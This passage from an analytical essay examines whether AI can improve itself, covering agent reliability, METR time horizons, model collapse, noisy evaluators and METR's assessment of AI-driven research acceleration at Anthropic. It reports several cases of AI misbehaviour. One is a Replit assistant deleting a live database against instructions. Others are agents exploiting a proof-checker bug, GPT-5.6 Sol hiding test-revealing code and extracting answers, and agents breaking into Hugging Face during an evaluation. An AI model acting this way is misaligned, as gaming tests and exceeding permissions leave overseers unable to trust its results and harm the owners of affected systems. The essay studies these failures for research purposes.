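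The effect on users can be large. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, so a benchmark that counts the best of five attempts would make it look almost perfect. But the agent will succeed all five times only 33% of the time.

The study's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The researchers combined this with measures of how much the agent's actions and costs varied, how well it coped with changes, and how well it could predict its own success. They conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, and much less than accuracy did. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

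The formula makes progress look somewhat worse than it was. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. A model that improves from zero successes to three therefore drops from 1 to 0.04, though any user would prefer the improved model. This may be one reason smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. The main finding still holds, because the agents did fail at tasks they had shown they could do.

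Newer models did better in other respects. They broke rules such as the requirement to check a customer's identity much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their confidence also became better calibrated, meaning that when a model claimed to be 80% sure, it was right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without showing which tasks it got wrong, for example if it succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one. The ability to tell successes from failures is more useful to anyone deciding which results to check by hand, and it improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

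### How errors compound over long tasks

Small failure rates matter more as tasks get longer. If a job has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Raising the chance of success per step to 99.9% raises the chance for the whole job to 90%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It gives agents software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and fits a curve to the results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate on the curve is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

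Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's data roughly fit a constant risk of failure throughout a task. If the risk per minute is λ, the chance of getting through t minutes is e^(−λt). This equals 0.5 at t = 0.693/λ and 0.8 at t = 0.223/λ, so the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit that pattern. In late 2025 METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Given that 50% horizon, constant risk would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than constant risk predicts, but its success rate also fell more slowly as tasks got longer. At constant risk it would complete about 6% of 20-hour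 tasks, whereas a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two measured points, gives about 30%. Both estimates go far beyond what the data can support in detail, but the gap between them shows how much the assumption of constant risk matters.

A natural explanation is that failures cluster in particular tasks. Some half-hour jobs contain something the model can't do, while some much longer ones consist entirely of things it does well. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raise a related objection to the whole measure, which is that the time people take depends on many things besides difficulty. They argue that one could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both. They also point out that METR tests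 only software tasks. Their objection is a good reason not to read a five-hour horizon as the ability to do any five-hour job. It is a weaker objection to comparing models on the same tasks, as METR's trend does.

METR has since changed its tasks and recorded much longer 50% horizons. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons because too few of its current tasks are that long.

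The 80% horizon has also been growing quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, closing a tenfold gap like Opus 4.5's takes about 14 months. If the trend continues, AI systems next year would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that their predecessors complete half the time this year. But many uses need a much higher success rate, and METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon well.

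### When retries and checks make unreliable steps reliable

The compounding calculation applies only if nobody notices mistakes. People also make errors in long projects, but they find and correct many of them, and software can organise AI agents to do the same. Suppose a checker examines each step of the 100-step job, catches 90% of the errors and sends those steps back for another try, without ever rejecting correct work. The error rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance that the whole job succeeds rises from 37% to 90%.

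In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error per million moves, a single pass would succeed only about 35% of the time. Their system gave each move to separate agents, discarded badly formatted answers, and took votes until one move was far enough ahead. It finished without an error. But the puzzle divides into tiny steps more neatly than most real projects do, the agents were given a strategy to follow, and all correct answers looked the same, which made votes easy to count.

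Voting and checking also work only if mistakes are fairly independent. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 90% of the time. KataGo's search checked millions of continuations with the same network, but this didn't remove its blind spot. Using a different program might not have helped much either, because the ring attack also worked on other leading Go programs, which had learned in a similar way.

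Retrying can't undo some failures. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a second attempt would not have restored the data. Agents can take many risks in a copy of the software that is easy to reset, but they need to be much more reliable, or have a person's approval, before they act on the live system.

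Unreliable steps can produce reliable work if errors are visible, mistakes differ between attempts, and a failed attempt does little harm. In programming, running tests and measuring speed expose many errors, but a mistake in legal advice may go unnoticed until a court rules on the matter.

### What brittleness would do to self-improvement

Much of AI research meets these conditions. An agent can run a small experiment in isolation, see whether the loss falls, and start again if the code crashes. If the test is trustworthy, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so the main effect of inconsistency is that the work uses more compute. For such work, the 50% horizon is a reasonable guide to what AI systems can contribute, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters much less.

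Mistakes do more damage in a long training run, where an error in the third week can waste a lot of expensive chip time. Developers can save copies of the model and return to the last good one, but only if somebody notices that something went wrong. Until agents are better at telling their own successes from failures, people will need to monitor such runs, which slows the self-improvement loop but doesn't stop it.

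Distribution shift is harder to dismiss, because each new generation of AI would create situations that no earlier one had met. A method that works on small models may fail on a much larger one. Researchers deal with this by testing methods at several model sizes before committing to a large training run, and AI systems could do the same. This testing lengthens every cycle, and some failures will appear only at full size.

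Self-improvement may leave flaws in place if the process never tests for them. Over years of self-play, KataGo became far stronger than any human but kept a weakness that amateurs can understand, because its practice games almost never exposed it. An AI research system could likewise become superhuman on average while passing its flaws from one generation to the next, especially if copies of one model do both the research and the checking. People or differently trained systems could search for such flaws, as Wang's team did, but in Go the search took far more resources than the repairs.

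Brittleness would therefore mostly limit where the resulting systems can be used safely. They could be excellent at research where failed attempts are acceptable, but still be a poor choice for running a power grid, where one failure can be disastrous, or defending a network, where an attacker is looking for weaknesses.

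## Can a system improve by learning from its own output and its own judgement?

KataGo became superhuman at Go by learning from games against itself, but those games also left it with a weakness that amateurs can exploit. Language models can learn from themselves in a similar way, by writing their own training text and grading their own answers. Developers have a strong reason to let them do both, because human-written text is running short.

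### Model collapse in a bell curve

Training repeatedly on earlier models' output can cause model collapse, which we can illustrate with a bell curve. The curve is defined by its mean and its variance, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a true curve and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. We then discard the samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat.

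Each fit slightly underestimates the spread, because it measures distances from the samples' own mean, which is closer to the samples than the true mean is. On average, the new variance is 99% of the previous one, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%. Most runs end up narrower than this, with a median of about 13%, because a few runs in which the curve happened to widen pull up the average. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance), because nothing in the process corrects it.

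Larger samples slow the decay. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance would still be 99% of the original after 100 rounds. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so common patterns would survive many rounds, but rare ones are more easily lost. Suppose a model mentions a fact in one document in a million, and writes a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next model can't learn it from them.

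*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of collapse besides sampling error. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when somebody fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Larger samples don't reliably remove these errors, and each generation passes them on to the next.

### How much real data prevents collapse?

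Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later generation on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the usual end state as homogeneous and often meaningless output. But when Shumailov's team kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor.

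Developers can keep their old data when they train new models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each new model on the original data and everything that earlier models had generated, and collapse no longer occurred. The bell curve behaves the same way. If every fit uses all the samples so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data in round k, and the expected loss of variance in that round is 1/(100k²) instead of 1/100. These losses add up to less than 2%, however many rounds there are. However, the dataset keeps growing, reaching 10,000 samples by round 100.

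Another option is to keep the dataset the same size and mix some fresh real data into every round. Recent papers seem to disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% makes a qualitative difference. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough, and calculates that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

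The bell curve shows how both could be right. One real sample in every batch of 100 keeps the expected variance from falling to zero, but the variance still settles at only about 66% of the original. With ten real samples in every batch, it settles at about 95%.

Whether 66% counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked for error that grows without limit, a much more severe failure.

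The safe share also depends on the kind of model. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In one of its experiments, with 10% fresh data in each round, the distribution spread out as errors accumulated, whereas the bell curve narrows. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists earlier results in which a little synthetic data did serious harm, and others in which synthetic data was harmless or even useful. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey of self-improvement research that nobody has established the minimum amount of outside data a self-training loop needs.

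*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that many remedies also assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the data, or has labels for it. A laboratory can usually meet these conditions for text its own models write. It can't meet them for new web pages of unknown origin, so accidental contamination of web text may be harder to manage than deliberate use of synthetic data.

### Zenil's argument against a closed loop

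In January 2026 the computer scientist Hector Zenil used model collapse to argue that current language models can't improve themselves into a singularity. Chen and colleagues count his argument among the strongest formal results on the sceptical side.

It relies on the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits that B reveals about A, on average. If a model Q learns about the world M only through data X, then

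I(M;Q) ≤ I(M;X)

The model therefore can't contain more information about the world than its data did. Training a second model on the first one's output adds another step to the chain, which can lose some of that information but can't add any.

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true chance of heads could easily be 55% or 65%. They then program a simulator to give heads 60% of the time and run it a million times. From the simulated tosses they can estimate the simulator's setting to within about 0.05 points, but they learn nothing more about the coin. If they mistook the simulated tosses for real ones, they would think their estimate was 100 times as precise as it is.

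Zenil then considers a series of models, each trained on a mixture of fresh data from the world and output from the previous model. If the share of fresh data tends to zero, so does its corrective effect, and the models' errors accumulate. He thinks the usual story of a singularity requires the share to tend to zero, because the system is supposed to depend less and less on anything outside itself.

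His remedy is symbolic model synthesis, in which the system searches for explicit programs or equations that could have produced the data. Given the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, the search might find the rule n², which also gives the thousandth term. The underlying theory weights each program by 2^(−length in bits), so every additional bit halves a program's weight. The exact calculation is impossible even in principle, so practical versions enumerate many small programs and check their output.

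### Where the argument falls short

Zenil's theorem concerns the information available to a closed loop, not what the loop can do with it. Computation can make information usable without adding any. The number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes work. The rules of Go likewise determine the best move in every position, yet someone who knows only the rules plays badly. Much AI research may be this kind of problem, since a better training algorithm consists of mathematics and code, and laboratories already have a great deal of data to try it on.

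The inequality applies to Zenil's remedy too. A program search can't produce more information about the world than its existing data contains, unless it also proposes new experiments and somebody runs them. It may, however, have a better way of choosing among explanations. If a symbolic system can make useful progress by processing old data better, the inequality alone can't rule out the same for a neural network.

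A model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks. In the version of the bell-curve example that keeps every sample, the real share falls to 1% by round 100 and continues towards zero, but the expected variance stays above 98% of its original value. Zenil's result concerns models that learn mainly from their immediate predecessor. Keeping old data prevents the decay but doesn't improve on the first fit.

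Real AI systems also receive signals from outside. When an agent runs a program, the computer determines the result, whatever the model expected. A system can gain information about the world by timing code on a new chip, measuring a small model's loss on unseen human text, running a laboratory experiment or recording whether a customer accepts an answer. These signals can be valuable even if they make up a tiny part of the training data. For example, if a test correctly picks the best of 100 candidate programs, the choice conveys at most 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), but the next model can train on the entire program.

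Zenil anticipated part of this objection. He accepts that a game engine or a compiler can provide reliable feedback, but argues that no perfect evaluator exists for open-ended reasoning or for the physical world. A learned evaluator can degrade like any other model, and a system can learn to exploit a simple fixed one. In a later version of the argument, he describes Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as partly symbolic systems, which he considers better candidates for self-improvement, though still limited. His argument is therefore strongest against a purely statistical model that learns only from itself, and no leading laboratory depends on one. His point about evaluators is much more relevant to the systems they do use, although an evaluator can be useful without being perfect.

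### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far one can trust their verdicts:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, accept only results that follow from stated rules.
2. Execution feedback comes from running something, such as a test suite or a benchmark. Bad code can still pass if the tests don't cover its faults.
3. Learned judges are models that score other models' work. They can only be as good as their own understanding of the task.
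4. Intrinsic signals include a model's confidence and how often it gives the same answer. They are cheap and work on any task, but are the easiest to game.

The survey finds that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluators are strongest. Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". It may be partly due to the tasks themselves, since tasks with formal verifiers tend to be precisely defined, which could make them easier to learn anyway.

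A model's agreement with itself is a poor guide to accuracy when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers each of two questions 100 times. On the first, 60 answers are right and 40 share the same mistake. On the second, 40 are right and 60 share the same mistake. Training that rewards the majority answer pushes the model towards 100% accuracy on the first question and 0% on the second. The model becomes more consistent and more confident, but its average accuracy stays at 50%. Whether this kind of training helps overall depends on whether the model already tends to be right.

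Experiments on self-criticism show similar limits. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which models' revisions of their own work stopped helping after a few rounds, and other research in which models without outside feedback often made their reasoning worse. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, but after a single outside check in the third round, the answers began changing again. A good answer also needs fewer changes as it improves, so the fall alone doesn't prove that revision had become useless. The effect of the outside check is stronger evidence that the models had been missing something.

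### Games, proofs and work without a test

Go shows how far a system can get on self-generated data with a reliable evaluator. DeepMind's 2017 system AlphaGo Zero was given the rules but no human games, and it started by playing at random. For each move, its neural network suggested candidates, and a search explored where they might lead. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next search better. The network's evaluations affected which games it trained on, but only the rules determined who won them. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

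Genewein and colleagues think language models might bootstrap themselves in a similar way. A model could spend extra computing power searching for a better answer, then train on that answer so that it can produce it more easily next time. If this worked broadly, developers could use computing power to generate training data and get around the shortage of human text.

Some methods have the model write the problems as well. In R-Zero, a system covered in the survey by Chen and colleagues, one copy of a model sets problems at the limit of what another copy can solve, and both learn from the results. Researchers call this approach "zero-data", though the model was pre-trained on an enormous amount of human text. The approach works well when a program can check the answers. The problem-setter may still come to produce only a narrow range of problems that reliably earn rewards, leaving the solver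 little new to learn.

Proof checkers make mathematics an especially good field for a model to learn from its own output. Lean, the best-known checker, tests every step of a proof written in its formal language. A model can attempt a theorem thousands of times and learn from the proofs that pass, because the checker rejects errors however persuasive they are. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced in a single batch, many of them with proofs in Lean. But a checker can't test whether the formal statement matches the original question, or whether the theorem is worth proving.

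Few tasks outside mathematics and software have such a clear test. Chen and colleagues report that when nine language models revised drafts of literary translations, the revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently. A model can often detect awkward phrasing from the sentence alone, but to check the meaning it must return to the source and understand it correctly. In AI research, the corresponding difficulty is judging which questions are worth pursuing.

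Even with a good evaluator, the training algorithm itself can make a model worse. Chen and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning on code in which the success rate first rose and then collapsed, in some cases almost to zero, even though the rewards came from real tests.

### Choosing the best of many with a noisy test

Most evaluators in AI research are noisy, because a new training method may do well on a small test by luck. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 changes to its training method. Their true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2. The measured effects have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The best of 100 normally distributed values lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the change that scores best appears to improve the system by about 5.6.

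Only a fifth of the variance in the measurements comes from real differences (1 out of 1 + 4), so on average a fifth of the winner's apparent gain is real, or about 1.1. With a perfect test, the winner's real gain would have been 2.5. The system has still improved, but over ten such rounds the reported gains would add up to 56, when the true total was about 11.

Testing more candidates helps little. The best of 10,000 would appear to gain 8.6 but really gain about 1.7. The system would do slightly better by testing the original 100 candidates four times each and averaging the results. That halves the noise and raises the true gain to about 1.8, with 400 tests instead of 10,000. Testing the winner again on fresh data would give an unbiased estimate of its value but wouldn't find a better candidate.

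Repeating the test helps only when its errors are random. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug that gives it an apparent gain of 20 and no real gain, it will win every time it appears, however often the system repeats the test. A pool of 100 candidates has only about a 10% chance of including such an exploit, so the expected true gain is still about 1. A pool of 10,000 almost certainly includes one, so the extra search lowers the expected true gain to nearly zero. Leo Gao and colleagues found a related pattern in language models, where training harder against a learned judge first raised the real quality of the answers and then lowered it.

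### When a model games its test

In reward hacking, a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task. Even a proof checker can have such a flaw. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop it.

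Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

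METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

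The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal independent oversight.

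People at METR could look for cheating and argue about how to score it, but an automated loop that kept whichever model scored highest would favour models that cheat well. It might then use those models to build and judge their successors.

A system can sometimes detect that its measure has stopped working. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran four rounds of further training on a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks, without human intervention. Some candidates set new records on the system's own development test without improving on an external one. The system identified the mismatch and began to treat the misleading score as evidence against a candidate. The result is promising, but the system could detect the problem only because it had an external test for comparison.

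### Judging a system better than any person

Genewein and colleagues use the term "Evaluation Problem" for the general difficulty of providing the feedback that self-improvement needs. This feedback must be frequent, cover general intelligence instead of a few isolated skills, still work when the system is better than any human judge, and scale as fast as the system improves. They consider the lack of it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Without this feedback, the loop could stall or optimise for the wrong thing.

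Benchmarks already become too easy faster than researchers can replace them. Automated evaluators also tend to cover only the behaviour their designers expected. Genewein and colleagues give the example of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later judged that the agents' main aim was probably to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

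Some measures work beyond human ability. Two Go programs can play each other, and the score shows which is stronger even if no person understands their moves. A language model's loss on unseen text can likewise keep falling long after the model has become better than people at predicting the next token. Genewein and colleagues suggest contests between systems and automatically generated tests as possible ways forward. However, a system such as KataGo can win contests without being generally intelligent, and the team says that combining generality with safety remains an open problem.

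Their other suggestion is to judge systems by open-ended achievements, such as scientific progress. A drug that cures patients is convincing evidence even if nobody understands how the system found it. But such evidence is rare and slow to arrive, so a loop that depended on it would run slowly.

### What weak evaluators would do to self-improvement

A model that learned only from its latest output and its own judgement of that output would very probably stop improving, and might get worse. A self-improving system does not have to learn this way, because even without human supervision it can learn from outside signals and keep the original human data. Model collapse is therefore mainly an engineering problem for laboratories, though it could become more expensive to solve if clean data gets harder to find.

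Noisy evaluators are more likely to slow the loop, and the effect grows as improvements get smaller. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose the easy gains have run out and the true effects now have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. With the same noisy test, the winner's true gain falls from about 1.1 to 0.0125, a factor of 90. The system would have to test every candidate 100 times to raise the gain to 0.11, a tenth of the original. If each round of self-improvement leaves smaller gains to find, the amount of testing needed to recognise them can rise much faster than the gains shrink. This would lower r, and could push it below one unless computing power or experimental design improved at a similar rate.

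Evaluators also affect which abilities improve. Coding, formal mathematics and parts of chip design have fast and fairly trustworthy tests, so a system that learns from its own output could improve quickly at them without much human judgement. AI research benefits from all three. Psychotherapy and diplomacy have no comparable tests, because results may take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. Systems could still improve at such work if general reasoning carries over from fields with good tests, but someone would have to find a way to measure whether it does.

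## How much of AI research can AI systems do today?

AI research includes both tasks that a program can check, such as making training code run faster, and decisions that it can't, such as which question to pursue next. AI systems now do much of the checkable work at leading laboratories. The most detailed evidence on how much this speeds up progress comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration.

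METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, data on computing power and headcount, and internal documents about research that AI systems had done on their own. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of data, according to METR's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

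A large acceleration would normally be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. Some other input would have to grow very fast to double the pace. METR's team still disagrees about the result. Most of those who worked on the project now accept the estimate of a twofold acceleration, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

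### What "twice as fast" measures

The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's method assumes that a model's result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known results. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 30 points above scores 95%. Each further 10-point gain in capability adds less to the score as the benchmark becomes easy for the model, and the index corrects for this.

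Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index has no natural unit, so gaining points twice as fast doesn't mean that the models became useful twice as quickly or that researchers had twice as many good ideas.

Anthropic had published lower acceleration figures, 1.7 in the document it released with Claude Haiku 5.5 and at least 1.5 in the one for Opus 5.5. METR got a higher number because it included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure close to two.

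Toby Ord has made the strongest objection, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a run like that usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord estimates that, without this jump, models are improving 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, if they used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the past year, 5 of them from the jump, the underlying gain is 14 points.

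METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate but arrive in uneven steps, and a large step would make the year it arrives look unusually good. The newer internal models are better evidence that a jump isn't the whole explanation. If progress had returned to its old rate after Mythos, the estimate should have fallen when later models were included, but it rose. Even Ord's figure would be an acceleration, though a much smaller one.

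METR warns that its baseline, Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies than when it is compared with its own past. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up, in which case it could speed up by using ideas that others had already proved, without research at the frontier getting any faster. Or it may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said he came away convinced.

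All these estimates depend on tasks that are easy to grade. Benjamin Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index may lean towards coding by agents, where the company's models are especially strong. METR can't say how much the acceleration carries over to broader, less well-defined work. The index may also miss some progress. AI scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

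### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but says this number is very uncertain. If 80% is AI's share of the added progress, a laboratory that had doubled its pace would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then make it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2).

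The published argument works partly by elimination. Compute didn't grow faster than before. Hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of these easily explains why it has lasted a year. AI use has grown throughout that time, and interviewees described large gains from it. The acceleration also began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time.

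The timing is less convincing than it first appears. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If so, either the causes that started the acceleration faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, or the combined effect kept rising. METR did see signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, which would fit the second possibility. But most of the evidence that could distinguish the two is in the part of the analysis that Anthropic removed.

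### Why employees' own estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an earlier survey, from March, in which 130 employees gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain in output from Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

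METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Suppose staff work takes up half the time between one model and the next, and the other half goes on training runs and experiments that nobody can hurry. If the staff work goes 12 times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

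1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

Even if staff could do their work instantly, the pace would only double. Employees could therefore be right about their own productivity without contradicting METR's estimate for the company.

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work may be wrong. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did real tasks with and without AI tools. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still evidence that people judge their own speed badly.

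Researchers also try more ideas when AI systems can do the work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions now turn up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The extra ideas are worth less and less, however, so running ten times as many experiments is less than ten times as much research, though it may not feel that way. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is on average only about one standard deviation better than the best of 10.

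Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from before Mythos was announced, says research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by a factor of only 1.4 in early 2026, rising to 1.6 within months.

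### What METR found AI could not yet do

METR found no highly significant contributions that AI had made entirely on its own to the most important stages of training. People told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them. There were early signs of autonomous work in several parts of the training process, and METR expects such work to play a larger role soon. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this description and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

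METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experimental compute, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR says it isn't confident in its current view.

This finding does not prove that no bottleneck exists. A shortage that nobody has hit yet is hard to see in past data, and Anthropic's staff may not know which one will come first. The finding is still important evidence about the limitations of machine learning, because METR had access to Anthropic's internal figures on data efficiency and reinforcement learning. If a lack of data were about to halt progress at the company, those figures would probably show signs of it. Whether progress can keep speeding up is a separate question, since it can continue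 for a year without accelerating further.

### What readers can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

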